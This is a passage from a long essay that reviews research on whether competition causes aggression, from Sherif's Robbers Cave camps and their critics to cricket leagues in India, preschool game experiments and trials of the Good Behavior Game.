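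Sherif's explanation of what happened is now called realistic conflict theory. When two groups want something that only one of them can have, their members come to dislike, insult and attack each other. The hostility fades when the groups share a goal that neither can reach alone. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif (1958) accepts that a harsh childhood may make one person more prejudiced than another, but argues that personality can't explain why nearly everyone on one side turns against the other.

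Under the General Aggression Model, competing builds aggressive habits, so players should become harsher towards people in general. Realistic conflict theory instead predicts that their hostility will be aimed at the rival group, including members who never played against them, and will depend on relations between the two groups at the time.

### The tournament at Robbers Cave

*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes the third and most famous camp, held in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The 22 boys were about 11 years old, white, Protestant and middle-class, and had not met before. They arrived as two groups of 11 and spent about a week apart, hiking, swimming and camping. Each group acquired a leader, a flag, its own customs and a name, the Rattlers and the Eagles. Two Eagles then went home because they were homesick, leaving nine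 in that group.

Some rivalry existed before anyone offered a prize. When the staff told each group that there were other boys in the park, both immediately wanted to challenge them at baseball. The Rattlers already thought of the ball field as theirs and resented hearing other boys play on it.

The tournament took four days and included baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent-pitching, cabin inspections and a treasure hunt. The winning team would get a trophy and each of its members would get a medal and a four-bladed knife, while the losers would get nothing.

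The boys began trading insults before the first baseball game started. For two days they still gave three cheers for the losing side, as they had learned to do at home, but then sportsmanship gave way to abuse. Contests involving direct physical struggle, above all the tug-of-war, made the boys most hostile. This is hard to reconcile with catharsis, since a boy who has spent nearly an hour pulling on a rope against his rivals has had plenty of opportunity to release his aggression.

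The hostility soon spread beyond the games. After losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles noticed the Rattlers' flag on the ball field, set fire to it and hung up the remains. The next morning the Rattlers seized the Eagles' flag in return, and the staff had to break up fist fights. That night the Rattlers darkened their faces, raided the Eagles' cabin, turned over beds and stole a pair of jeans, which they painted orange and carried as a flag. The following morning the Eagles raided the Rattlers' cabin with sticks and bats, then filled socks with rocks in case the Rattlers came back.

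When the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers raided them again and took the knives and medals. The Rattlers offered to return them if the Eagles crawled on their bellies. Several boys started fighting, and the staff forced the Rattlers back up the trail one by one.

### Whom the hostility reached

Boys who had not competed also insulted the other team. The Rattlers had two more players than the Eagles, so two of them sat out the first baseball game. One, Everett, cursed the Eagles more loudly than anyone on the field. The other, Harrison, was injured and arrived after the insults had begun. He had never spoken to an Eagle, but he started yelling at them too. No opponent had done anything to either boy in play, and they seem to have picked up the hostility from their own side. Habits formed by practice would not explain this.

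The hostility also extended to anything connected with the rival group. The Rattlers shouted abuse at the Eagles' adult staff. Later, when a Rattler noticed that his pencil was "Eagle" brand, he dropped it and announced he wouldn't touch it, and most of the others did the same.

The staff waited a day after the tournament before measuring the boys' attitudes, to avoid recording a passing mood. When the boys named their friends, only 6.4 percent of the Rattlers' choices and 7.5 percent of the Eagles' were from the other group. When they named the people they most disliked, the figures were 75 and 95 percent. The boys also rated each group on six words they had used during the tournament, such as "brave", "sneaky" and "stinkers". Unfavourable answers made up 53 percent of the Rattlers' ratings of the Eagles and 77 percent of the Eagles' ratings of the Rattlers.

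There is much less evidence about how the boys treated anyone else, which Sherif and colleagues did not test. On the day after the tournament, the Eagles went to a public lake, where they kept to themselves. Their only recorded exchange with a stranger came when one of them bumped into somebody and said "Excuse me". That hardly suggests general hostility, but one exchange is too little evidence to rule it out.

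The boys also got angry at their own teammates. When the Rattlers lost at baseball, they blamed one another, and one wrote a letter asking to go home. Mason, the Eagles' captain, threatened to beat up teammates who didn't try harder. These quarrels passed quickly, and the boys would soon side together against the other group. This pattern fits two of the accounts of competition, since losing made the boys irritable with whoever was nearby, but the lasting hostility was directed at the rival team.

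### Shared goals as a remedy

After the tournament, the staff first tried simply bringing the groups together. Over the next few days the boys ate in the same hall, watched films and let off firecrackers on the Fourth of July, but they sat apart, jeered, and twice threw food at each other. Sherif and colleagues concluded that contact alone does not reduce hostility, even during pleasant activities.

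The staff then arranged problems that took both groups to solve. They shut off the camp's water supply at the tank, put boulders over the valve, and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They told the boys that it would take about 25 people to find out what was wrong. Thirsty boys from both groups worked on the tap for 45 minutes, sharing knives and advice. When the water came, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had no canteens with them.

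That evening they threw food at each other again, so solving one shared problem had not ended the hostility. The staff told the boys that a film would cost $15, which the camp couldn't pay in full, and each group agreed to put in $3.50. On a camping trip, the staff pretended that the truck going to fetch lunch had broken down on a slope. The boys pulled it with their tug-of-war rope, at first in two lines that mostly followed the old groups, and then mixed together. By the end, most of them wanted to go home on the same bus. On the way, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone.

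| Measure | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, end of camp | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, end of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends chosen from the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Disliked boys chosen from the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

A Rattler who picked friends at random from the other 19 boys would have chosen Eagles 47 percent of the time, because there were nine of them. An Eagle would have chosen Rattlers 58 percent of the time. By this standard the Rattlers had come most of the way back to indifference about who belonged to which group, while the Eagles had not. (The counts printed for the Eagles, 15 choices out of 56, give 27 percent rather than 23, but this makes little difference.)

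The hostility outlasted the contests by several days but had largely gone about a week after the tournament. It faded too quickly to be a lasting change in the boys' disposition. Their view of one particular group had changed, and it changed again when that group became useful to them.

It is less certain that the shared goals ended the hostility. The staff tried contact first and shared goals afterwards, so time alone could explain part of the improvement. The early meetings were not a fair test of contact either. At the first, the boys were still rivals because they were finishing a bean-collecting contest with a $5 prize. The adults also walked away at the start of each meeting and did not stop the food fights. The morning after the water problem, the cook told the boys that the mess was keeping her from preparing good meals, and they stopped throwing food, so a similar comment from an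 adult might have worked days earlier.

Later research suggests why shared goals could work. The encyclopedia entry *Superordinate Goals* describes a 2001 study in which Dovidio and colleagues led members of two groups to think of themselves as one larger group, which improved their attitudes towards their former rivals. On this account, pulling the truck helped mainly because it led the boys to see themselves as one group. Cooperative classroom methods build on the same idea.

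### What the staff arranged

The original report openly describes a good deal of manipulation by the staff. They included events that they judged themselves, such as cabin inspections and skits, so they could adjust the points and keep both teams hoping to win. They planned the treasure hunt's routes so that the Eagles would finish first. After the flag-burning, they timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would reach the field first and find the remains.

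The psychologist Gina Perry later went through Sherif's archive and interviewed some of his staff and former campers. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) reports that O. J. Harvey, who organised the 1954 camp, had watched boys in school playgrounds and picked athletic ones because they were more likely to be competitive. Harvey told her that the staff let the Eagles win because they feared the homesick team would fall apart if it lost. The published report gives much the same reason.

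Perry's other findings are more damaging. She writes that staff across the three camps provided matches for burning flags, photographed raids, and were present while boys planned revenge. According to Sherif and colleagues, one of the Eagles "found matches". Perry also describes adults who ignored bullying and name-calling that an ordinary camp would have stopped. At Robbers Cave, two cooks threatened to quit unless Sherif did something about the swearing and food-throwing.

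An adult who watches a raid and takes photographs may make the boys think he approves. One former camper, Walt, told Perry that he and some others had destroyed an old piano, which didn't belong to a rival, by throwing bricks at it, and that no one came to stop them. If boys at these camps wrecked things even when no opponent was involved, some of the raiding probably came from the lack of supervision and not from the tournament.

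Perry's evidence also has limits, which she acknowledges in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (Perry, 2018). She spoke only to the men she could find who were willing to talk, and many remembered little after 60 years. She also added some dialogue and feelings to her book's account of the camps. But where the men did remember events, their accounts largely agreed with the official record. The raids and fights did happen, and the dispute is about what caused them.

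The staff don't seem to have told the boys to insult each other at first sight or to burn the flag, and they stopped the Eagles from retaliating on the night of the raid when somebody mentioned rocks. But they arranged for the score to be close and for the Rattlers to find the flag just before the Eagles arrived. They also tolerated almost everything short of injury. Robbers Cave is therefore good evidence that a tournament can lead to fighting outside the games when adults keep the rivalry tense and let the boys do as they like. It doesn't show what would have happened under ordinary supervision.

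There was also no comparison camp in which two groups met without a tournament. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues later showed that people can favour their own group without competition. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971), they divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which paintings they preferred, and the boys gave more money to members of their own group. Giving another group less money is much milder than attacking it with bats, but the Rattlers' early resentment about the ball field suggests that part of the hostility came from having two groups at all.

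### Why the other camps went differently

Textbooks usually describe only the last of Sherif's three camps, held in 1954. Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave* compares all three, using records from the psychology museum where she works. Only the 1954 camp ran as Sherif had planned.

| Camp | How the groups formed | Hostility between the teams | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949, Connecticut | Boys made friends, then staff split them up | Developed as planned | A joint game against outsiders brought temporary peace |
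| 1953, New York | Boys made friends, then staff split them up | Weak, with much resentment of the staff | Sherif stopped the study |
| 1954, Oklahoma | Two groups of strangers, kept apart at first | Insults, raids and fights | Reconciliation after shared tasks |

In 1953 the staff ran a tournament and again kept the scores close, but the teams, called the Panthers and the Pythons, did not become hostile to each other. According to Perry, one team congratulated its opponents on their good sportsmanship, and its senior counsellor called the boys "soft". As time ran out, some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other. A colleague who objected told Perry that the study was meant to be like watching a rat in a maze, where the researcher does not push the rat.

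The boys realised they were in an experiment. They had asked about microphones hanging from the rafters of the dining hall, and a rumour spread that the adults expected them to fight. Then one of them found a staff member's notebook of observations about the groups. The 1961 report says only that the study could not continue because the boys blamed the camp's administration for the friction. Bazar adds that Sherif at first acknowledged that the boys had seen through the experiment, but later wrote of "unfavorable conditions" and "errors in judgment". His 1958 article draws its conclusions from the 1949 and 1954 camps and leaves out the one where the tournament failed to produce hostility.

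This omission matters a great deal when there are only three camps. Sherif and colleagues tested whether individual boys' choices had changed by more than chance, but the boys in a camp influenced one another, so each camp is closer to a single observation than to 20. Competition led to serious hostility in two of the three camps.

Platow and Hunter (2014), who defend Sherif, explain the exception in *Necessarily collectivistic* by pointing out that the 1953 boys had made friends across the whole camp before the staff divided them. They already thought of themselves as one group, so they treated the tournament as friendly. The boys at Robbers Cave had no such ties. Platow and Hunter question the wisdom of faking a raid, but they think the contrast between the two camps indicates when competition turns hostile.

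Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the boys in 1949 had also made friends before the split and still became hostile. Something else must have differed in 1953, most likely the boys' anger at the staff. Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig, who observed that the adults in these experiments were a third group. If both teams suspected the adults of manipulating them, they had a common opponent.

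In 1949, the staff had already brought the teams together against a common opponent by having them jointly play softball against an outside team. Sherif wrote in 1958 that this was effective, although Bazar describes the peace as temporary and says that it created new conflict with a third group. Realistic conflict theory can thus accommodate the failed camp, but only after the fact, and a theory is difficult to refute if its proponents can choose the relevant groups afterwards. *Them and Us* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) fairly points out that an experiment manipulated to fit a theory doesn't prove the theory wrong. However, support for the theory then has to come from elsewhere.

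### Repetitions in Lebanon and England

The psychologist Lutfy Diab repeated the experiment with 18 boys from Beirut. According to the short notes in *Realistic conflict theory (RCT)*, each of his two teams, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, had five Christians and four Muslims. Fighting soon broke out between the teams rather than between Christians and Muslims.

With ten Christians and eight Muslims, about half of all pairs of boys differed in religion, and about half were on different teams. If the boys had fought only because they were bored or badly supervised, the fights should have followed neither division, and if they had brought old hostilities with them, the fights should have followed religion. The fights followed the teams, which suggests that the division created at the camp mattered more, at least for a while. But this was again a single camp, with fewer boys than Robbers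 Cave, and each team's victims were still its opponents in the competition.

In *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments*, Tyerman and Spencer (1983) studied scouts at a camp in England who already knew each other well. The scouts' groups became less united, although Sherif's account implies that groups should become more united as they compete. Relations between the groups varied with who was in each group and what its members wanted. Platow and Hunter take this study as support for their reading of the 1953 camp, because the scouts' competition stayed more friendly than hostile. However, Tyerman and Spencer found substantial support for Sherif's predictions about how individuals respond to appeals for cooperation between groups.

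The scouts had old friendships and an established organisation with its own standards of behaviour, and either could have kept the competition friendly. Most school and club teams are more like the scouts than like two groups of strangers in a remote park, because their players often know some of their opponents and expect to meet them again. The English result is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary sport, although two clubs from hostile neighbourhoods may be closer to the Rattlers and the Eagles.

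### Cricket leagues in India

The camps have too few groups to separate the effect of having opponents from everything else that happened. Lowe (2021) ran a much stronger test, reported in *Types of Contact*, with 1,261 men in eight locations in India, where caste, a hereditary social rank, still affects whom people befriend. At the start, pairs of men from the same broad caste group made up a share of friendships 1.5 to 2.4 times their share of all possible pairs, depending on the location.

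Lowe randomly assigned 800 of the men to play in cricket leagues and the other 461 not to play. Chance also determined how many of a player's teammates and opponents came from other castes, so among men playing the same sport in the same places, some faced mainly rivals from their own caste and others mainly rivals from different castes. One to three weeks after the leagues ended, Lowe measured how the men dealt with other castes in everyday matters, including friendship, trade and favouritism towards their own caste, and combined the results into an index.

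Men who faced only opponents from other castes scored 0.38 SD lower on this index than men who faced only opponents from their own. Having only teammates from other castes, compared with having none, raised the score by 0.23 SD. Both effects appeared off the field, weeks later, and both are in the direction that realistic conflict theory predicts, since teammates share a goal and opponents cannot both win.

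However, the evidence for the harmful effect of opponents is not strong. Its p-value was 0.07, just missing the conventional threshold for significance. That implies a standard error of about 0.21 SD and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.79 to 0.03 SD, so the true effect could be large or zero. Lowe's analysis also departed from its preregistered focus, which makes a borderline result less convincing.

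The figure of 0.38 SD also compares men whose opponents were all from other castes with men who had no such opponents. If the effect is proportional to the share of opponents from other castes, raising that share from a half to three quarters would lower a man's score by only about 0.1 SD. In most leagues, the differences between players' opponents are closer to this than to all or none.

Overall, men who played in the leagues did better on cross-caste behaviour than men who did not. This is consistent with the result for opponents, which compares players with other players. A league also gives men teammates, a common interest and a reason to spend evenings in the same place. In this setting, those benefits outweighed any harm from rivalry. Villagers deciding whether to start a league would care more about this overall result than about the effect of opponents alone.

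Lowe did not measure violence. A man who befriends or trades with fewer people from another caste may be cold or biased, but he isn't harming anyone in the sense that defines aggression. The experiment is evidence about how far a rivalry can spread, but not about whether it would lead to violence.

It is also unclear how far the effect spread. In a small community, the men from other castes whom a player could befriend or trade with may include his recent opponents. The lower score could partly reflect grudges against individual opponents and partly a less friendly attitude toward their caste. To separate the two, researchers would have to test how players treat people from their opponents' caste who had no connection with the league.

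The cricket leagues and the Beirut camp together suggest that hostility develops between whichever groups the contest sets against each other. In Beirut, each team included boys of both religions, so boys who were angry with the other team had no reason to blame a religion. When an Indian player's opponents all came from other castes, the division between teams matched one he already knew. If this is right, a school should see less trouble between two neighbourhoods when it mixes their children on teams than when it has the neighbourhoods play each other, even if every match is equally fierce.

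### Deliberate harm to members of a rival group

Other research has measured acts closer to aggression. In *Competition Between Organizational Groups* (2012), Goette, Huffman and colleagues studied trainee officers whom the Swiss army had randomly assigned to platoons. Two officers each chose whether to cooperate with or exploit the other for money, and a third could give up some of his own money to reduce theirs.

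When nothing suggested competition between platoons, the third officer mainly used this power against people who had exploited a partner. When there were cues of competition, he took more from members of other platoons, whether or not they had cooperated. Paying to take money from someone who has cooperated is a mild but deliberate harm.

This experiment separates favouritism from hostility better than the cricket leagues do, because an officer could favour his own platoon without hurting anyone. It indicates that belonging to different groups wasn't enough to make the officers harm outsiders, and that competition made them want to. But the officers made these decisions in an experiment while competition between platoons was on their minds, so we can't tell from the results whether they treated one another any worse a month later.

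Supporters can also become more aggressive, including toward people with no connection to the rival team. In *Family Violence and Football*, Card and Dahl (2011) compared American police reports of domestic violence with the results of professional football games. When the local team lost a game that bookmakers expected it to win by at least four points, reports of men attacking their wives or girlfriends at home rose by about 10 percent. Losses in games expected to be close had little effect, as did unexpected wins.

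Nobody can know in advance which favourites will lose, so violent men can't have sought out the upsets. This makes a causal explanation much more convincing than in most research on sport. The men had not competed or rehearsed anything, and the women they attacked were not rivals. Realistic conflict theory doesn't explain this, but Berkowitz's version of the frustration account does, because a defeat feels worse to someone who was counting on a win. The increase in violence was concentrated around the end of the game, so it looks like a burst of temper, though a severe one for the people it hits. The hostility at Robbers Cave, by contrast, lasted for days and was directed at one group.

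## Competitive and cooperative rewards among children

The teams at Sherif's camps had separate names, cabins and leaders as well as a prize that only one side could win, so it is hard to tell how much of their hostility came from the prize. Experiments with younger children can better isolate the effect of competition, because children can play nearly the same game under different rules for winning. In ordinary musical chairs, a child leaves each time the music stops. In a cooperative version, the teacher still takes chairs away but everyone stays in, and the game ends with all the players piled onto one chair.

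### Goals that help or hinder each other

Much of this research draws on a theory that the psychologist Morton Deutsch developed in his doctoral dissertation. According to Columbia University's *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, Deutsch concluded that what moves people toward or against one another depends on how they see their fates as linked. Two people's goals are positively linked when one person's success helps the other succeed, and negatively linked when it makes the other's success less likely.

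Suppose two children, Maya and Leo, are building with blocks. If both get a sticker for building a metre-high tower together, their goals are positively linked. If only the builder of the taller tower gets a sticker, their goals are negatively linked. If each gets a sticker for stacking ten blocks, whatever the other does, their goals are not linked.

Deutsch argued that the link affects three processes. Substitutability is how far other people's actions can fulfil your goals. Each block Maya adds is one fewer for Leo to add when they share a tower, but puts him further behind when they compete. Inducibility is openness to influence, so Leo should welcome Maya's advice about a wobbly base when they share a tower and distrust it when they compete. Cathexis is the attitude people form toward each other. If Maya builds well, Leo should come to like her when they share a tower and resent her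 when they compete.

People respond to how they see the link between their goals, which may not match the facts. *Cooperation, Competition, and Conflict* describes two boys who each wanted to be the first to water the garden with the same hose. They tugged at it until both were crying, then punched each other and called each other names, and neither watered the flowers. They could have taken turns, but they treated the hose as something only one of them could have.

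Deutsch's theory explains why Leo might want Maya to fail, but the rules determine whether he gains by making her fail. If the teacher isn't watching, Leo can win either by knocking over Maya's tower or by building a taller one. If the teacher disqualifies anyone who touches another child's blocks, the children still compete, but Leo can win only by building.

Once the teacher hands out the sticker, Leo has no more reason to hinder Maya, so the theory needs another step to explain any carry-over into his later behavior. *The influence of cooperation and competition on preschoolers' prosociality* describes people with a competitive orientation as expecting resistance from others and being less willing to help them. If Leo still expects resistance in the afternoon, he may snatch a toy instead of asking for it. This kind of carry-over should fade as he finds that his classmates are no longer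 working against him.

### Four preschool classes

In *Cooperative Games*, Bay-Hinitz, Peterson and Quilitch (1994) tested whether the effects of competitive and cooperative games carried over outside the games. They studied 70 children aged 4 and 5, in four classes at three preschools, where teachers led games for half an hour a day. The competitive games included musical chairs, tag, tug-of-war and board games such as Candy Land. The cooperative games included a version of musical chairs in which nobody has to leave.

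All four classes began with a period without organised games. Groups 1 and 2 then had competitive games, another period without games, and finally cooperative games. Groups 3 and 4 had cooperative games, then competitive games, then cooperative games again. The researchers started the phases on different days in different classes, so that an outside event such as a holiday could not easily explain all the changes.

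Observers counted aggressive and cooperative acts during the games. Other observers did the same during free play, when the children could draw, dress up or use the swings. This second count took place hours after the games, and as late as the next day in Groups 3 and 4. The table gives cooperative acts as a share of all the acts counted during free play.

| Class | Before competitive games | During the competitive phase | After competitive games |
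|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 83% (no games) | 53% | 89% (no games), then 97% (cooperative games) |
| Group 2 | 70% (no games) | About 70% | 76% (no games), then 83% (cooperative games) |
| Group 3 | 89% (cooperative games) | 73% | 94% (cooperative games) |
| Group 4 | 97% (cooperative games) | 83% | 95% (cooperative games) |

In three of the four classes, the children behaved less cooperatively in free play during the competitive phase. They were no longer competing for a prize, and the teachers gave them less attention than during the games, so the change had carried over from the games to free play. It also lasted too long for arousal to explain, since arousal from a game of musical chairs does not persist for hours.

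The recovery counts against a lasting change in disposition. Group 1's cooperative share returned to 89 percent because the competitive games had stopped, without any cooperative games. Groups 3 and 4 are weaker evidence because they went straight on to cooperative games, which may have improved their behaviour independently. The study lasted only about two months, so it can't show what years of competitive games would do.

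The relation between participation and behaviour in free play is harder to explain. In Group 2, 83 percent of the children joined in the competitive games, and the group's cooperative share fell from 80 to 46 percent during the games but hardly changed in free play. In Group 1, only 36 percent joined in, yet free play changed the most. If children carried over what they had practised, free play should have changed more in Group 2. Perhaps a few quarrelsome players in Group 1 upset the rest of the class, whom the observers also counted. But with only four classes, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

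Another problem is that Bay-Hinitz and colleagues reported a ratio of cooperative to aggressive acts, which can fall because children become more aggressive or because they cooperate less. Suppose the observers in Group 1 had counted 83 cooperative and 17 aggressive acts before the competitive games. The cooperative share would fall from 83 to 53 percent if aggressive acts rose to 74 and cooperative acts stayed the same, or if cooperative acts dropped to 19 and aggressive acts stayed the same.

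Teachers' reports suggest that aggression did rise, at least during the games. All four teachers the researchers interviewed noticed more of it, and three heard more remarks such as "I hate you, I don't want to play with you". One asked to end the competitive phase as soon as possible. But the teachers knew which games the children were playing, and the researchers defined aggression broadly, to include resisting instructions and saying that one disliked somebody as well as hitting and kicking.

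As at Sherif's camps, the children influenced one another, so the four classes provide far fewer than 70 independent observations. Bay-Hinitz and colleagues did no statistical tests. Their experiment makes it plausible that competitive games can worsen relations among classmates for several hours. It provides no evidence about how the children treated anyone else, such as a brother or a child from another class.

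### Other experiments with children's games

An earlier experiment suggested that games with winners don't always make children more aggressive. Bay-Hinitz and colleagues report that Murphy, Hutchison and Bailey (1983) replaced unstructured play in an elementary-school playground with rope jumping and foot races, and aggression fell. A foot race has a winner, but the children run without touching each other, and an adult is usually watching. The researchers also introduced a time-out procedure, so the games may not have caused the drop.

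In other studies, children soon got used to competing or did not become more aggressive at all. In *Cooperative Games and Children's Positive Behaviors*, Pfister, Austin and Finlinson (2000) observed 39 four-year-olds during six weeks of games. The children behaved more negatively during competitive games than during cooperative ones, but only in the first week of competition. Zan and Hildebrandt (2003) found that first-graders were no more aggressive during competitive board games than during cooperative ones. Neither result covers behaviour after the games, but if the negative behaviour fades within a week, children have less hostility to carry over.

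The best test of carry-over is a Swedish study, *The behavioral effects of cooperative and competitive board games in preschoolers* (Eriksson, Kenward and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wrote cooperative and competitive rules for the same six board games. They paired 65 children aged 4 to 6 by how competitive they were, then randomly assigned one child from each pair to each set of rules. The children played in groups of four, two or three times a week for six weeks. Within ten minutes of a game, the same four children did something else together, such as building a house for a toy mouse or drawing a castle. Two people scored videos of the children without knowing which rules each group had played by.

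Children who had played competitively scored 1.51 for antisocial behaviour, and children who had played cooperatively scored 1.26. The difference of 0.25 SD was not statistically significant, but its margin of error was about half a standard deviation either way, so a moderate effect remains possible. However, in a model that adjusted for age, sex and repeated testing of the same child, the estimated difference was only 0.04 points.

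The children did compete more with one another after competitive games, by about 0.7 standard deviations. If this is right, competitiveness carried over from the games much more than aggression did, if aggression carried over at all. But the two scorers often disagreed about what counted as competing. Their agreement was 0.36, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 for antisocial behaviour.

Eriksson and colleagues say they could not replicate the finding of Bay-Hinitz and colleagues. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The Swedish children played for 10 to 20 minutes a few times a week instead of half an hour every day, and an adult sat with each group of four. The Swedish children also played only board games. Pulling or shoving can help a child win tug-of-war or musical chairs, but not a board game. Bay-Hinitz and colleagues did not compare their physical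 games with their board games, so we don't know which caused the change in free play.

There is somewhat better evidence that competing makes young children less generous, though being less generous is not the same as being aggressive. *The influence of cooperation and competition on preschoolers' prosociality* cites an experiment in which children aged 4 to 6 thought they were in a drawing contest. Afterwards, they shared fewer crayons than children who had drawn without a contest, and fewer stickers, which had nothing to do with the drawing. *Playing a cooperative game promotes preschoolers' sharing with third-parties* found that cooperation can increase sharing with children who had not been in the game.

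Keleş (2026), in *Competition in Early Childhood*, reviewed 56 studies of children up to age 8 and concluded that whether competition was harmful or beneficial depended on the child, the design of the activity and what competing means in the child's culture. Keleş singled out elimination games such as musical chairs, in which the children who most need practice stop playing first.

### Cooperative learning and bullying

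Cooperative learning applies Deutsch's theory to schoolwork. In one common method, each member of a small group learns a different part of the material and teaches it to the others, so nobody can do well alone. Van Ryzin and Roseth tested cooperative learning in 15 middle schools in the Pacific Northwest, randomly assigning each school to start the programme or join a waiting list. The trial began with 1,460 seventh-graders and grew to 1,890 students in the second year as more eighth-graders joined, according to *Cooperative Learning*, an entry in Blueprints' register of prevention programmes.

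In surveys over the two years, students in the cooperative schools reported less bullying than students in the other schools. They also reported less alcohol use, fewer emotional problems, closer relationships with other students and more prosocial behaviour. Bullying often happens in corridors, on buses and online, so the result suggests that shared goals in lessons can improve how students treat each other elsewhere. The last survey took place while the programme was still running, so the surveys don't show whether the improvement would have lasted without it.

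The trial is much larger than the preschool experiments, but it has weaknesses. Students reported their own bullying, and those who had spent two years in cooperative lessons may have been less willing to admit to it. The programme's developer ran the trial, and 15 schools is a small number to randomise. Because the other schools taught as usual rather than through competition, the trial is evidence that cooperation reduces bullying, but not that competition increases it.

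Research on how well students get on has the same problem. An article in the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan summarises a 2008 meta-analysis by Roseth, Johnson and Johnson, which combined 148 studies of more than 17,000 early adolescents. Students had better relationships with their classmates when they learned together than when they competed or worked alone. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the benefits of working together, since students who worked alone weren't competing but still got on less well than those who cooperated. The finding is also about relationships in general, not aggression.

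### The Good Behavior Game

The Good Behavior Game complicates the idea that competition leads to aggression, because teams win by showing self-control. The teacher divides a class into teams, posts rules such as working quietly and staying seated, and counts each team's infractions. In some versions, only one team can win. If a child hits a member of the other team, his own team loses a point.

Spilles (2026) reports in *Competition Matters!* that the original game from 1969 rewarded only the team with the fewest infractions. In later versions, every team that stays below a set number of infractions wins. In Deutsch's terms, children's goals in these versions are positively linked within a team, because teammates depend on each other, but not linked between teams, because one team's success doesn't reduce another's chances.

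The best-known trial of the Good Behavior Game used a version that every team could win. *Effects of a Universal Classroom Behavior Management Program* (Kellam, Brown and colleagues, 2007) followed children who had started first grade in Baltimore in 1985. The trial covered 19 schools and 1,196 children, but only eight randomly chosen classes played the game. Their teachers divided each class into three teams with equal numbers of disruptive children and rewarded every team that had four or fewer infractions.

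The game was meant to change how children behaved when they were not playing it. At first, the Baltimore teachers announced each ten-minute session and gave out the rewards straight afterwards. Over two years, they extended the sessions to as long as three hours, stopped announcing them and delayed the rewards until the end of the day or week. The children then had to behave well without knowing whether the game was on, whereas athletes can bracket their morality because a whistle marks when play begins and ends.

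Kellam and colleagues interviewed the participants again at ages 19 to 21. Among men, 19 percent of those who had played the game had at some point met the criteria for drug abuse or dependence, compared with 38 percent of those from other classes in the same schools. The outcome most relevant to aggression is antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of violating other people's rights that can include repeated fights. American Institutes for Research's *Long Term Benefits of the Good Behavior Game* (2009) reports that 17 percent of those who had played the game had the disorder, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. Among men who had been highly aggressive in first grade, the rates were 41 percent for those who had played and 86 percent for those who had not.

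These striking last figures probably describe very few people. Among the same highly aggressive boys, Kellam and colleagues report drug disorders in 29 percent of players and 83 percent of non-players (p = 0.02). Counts of 5 of 17 players and 5 of 6 non-players would produce both percentages and the p-value. With twice as many boys, the same percentages would have given a p-value of about 0.001. So two or three boys could account for much of the difference.

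The next year's first-graders had the same teachers, who received less mentoring, and most of the effects were smaller. The game again reduced drug disorders among boys, but mainly among the less aggressive ones, the opposite of the first year's pattern. Blueprints' *Good Behavior Game* reports that, in both years, boys who started out very aggressive became less disruptive up to seventh grade if they had played the game. The finding that they were also less violent and criminal as young adults comes only from the first year's group.

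The Baltimore results are therefore some evidence that a reward rule in early childhood can affect a person's disposition more than ten years later. However, the change was for the better, and the children were practising self-control. The results fit the General Aggression Model's account of rehearsal but do not suggest that competition teaches aggression.

Later trials have been less encouraging. In *Playing the long game*, Troncoso and Humphrey (2021) followed 3,084 English children from 77 schools for four years, starting at age 6 or 7. About half the schools used the game for the first two years. It reduced concentration problems and made children with early conduct problems more prosocial, but it had no clear effect on disruptive behaviour, which includes aggression. They report that earlier trials typically found effects of 0.10 to 0.20 SD on outcomes such as conduct problems and peer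 relations.

The English children may have played the game too little. They played for about 18 hours over two years, in sessions of about 15 minutes. The two sets of schools were also not very different, because 67 percent of teachers in the schools without the game already gave group rewards at least once a week. These facts could help explain the weak result, but they don't show that more play would have worked.

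Djamnezhad, Bergström and colleagues (2025), in *Classroom effects of a preventive behavioral management program*, tested carry-over more directly in 43 Swedish classes from five schools. Over a school year, teachers' ratings of conduct problems in the classroom fell by 0.17 SD in classes with the game and by 0.01 SD in the others. In hallways, schoolyards and other shared areas, the ratings rose by 0.08 SD in classes with the game and by 0.06 SD in the others. The game may have improved behaviour a little in the classroom and not at all in the shared areas, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of either. Djamnezhad and colleagues had expected better behaviour in the shared areas by the end of the year, after teachers had begun to extend the game.

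### One winner, but no reward for harm

Every team could win in all three of these trials, so they don't test whether it matters that another team loses. Spilles tested this by randomly assigning 34 German primary-school classes to a version with one winning team or a version that both teams could win. The children played for 20 minutes a day for a week. Before and after, they rated how much they would like to sit next to each classmate, from 0 to 4. The analysis covered 609 children.

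The ratings rose by about 0.15 points more in the classes with one winner than in the other classes, where they did not change. Children in the one-winner classes did not become fonder of their teammates than of their opponents. These results are the reverse of what Deutsch's theory predicts, and they contrast with the insults at Robbers Cave. Spilles suggests that competing may have made the children pay more attention to their classmates or given them stronger shared emotions.

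The result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Spilles's statistical model allowed for classes starting with different ratings but not for their ratings changing by different amounts, so ordinary differences in how 34 classes got on that week could be mistaken for an effect of the rules. Spilles also did not measure aggression, and classmates might have become hostile in a longer rivalry. But the experiment makes it unlikely that having a losing team is enough to turn classmates against each other.

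| Activity | Who can win | What helps a child win | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive games, Bay-Hinitz and colleagues | One child or team | Outplaying others, in some games by pulling or shoving | Less cooperative free play in three of four classes |
| Competitive board games, Eriksson and colleagues | One child | Outplaying others, with an adult at the table | No clear change in antisocial behaviour |
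| Good Behavior Game with one winner, Spilles | One team | Self-control | Children liked their classmates slightly more |
| Good Behavior Game that all can win, Kellam and colleagues | Every team below the limit | Self-control | Fewer antisocial disorders in early adulthood |

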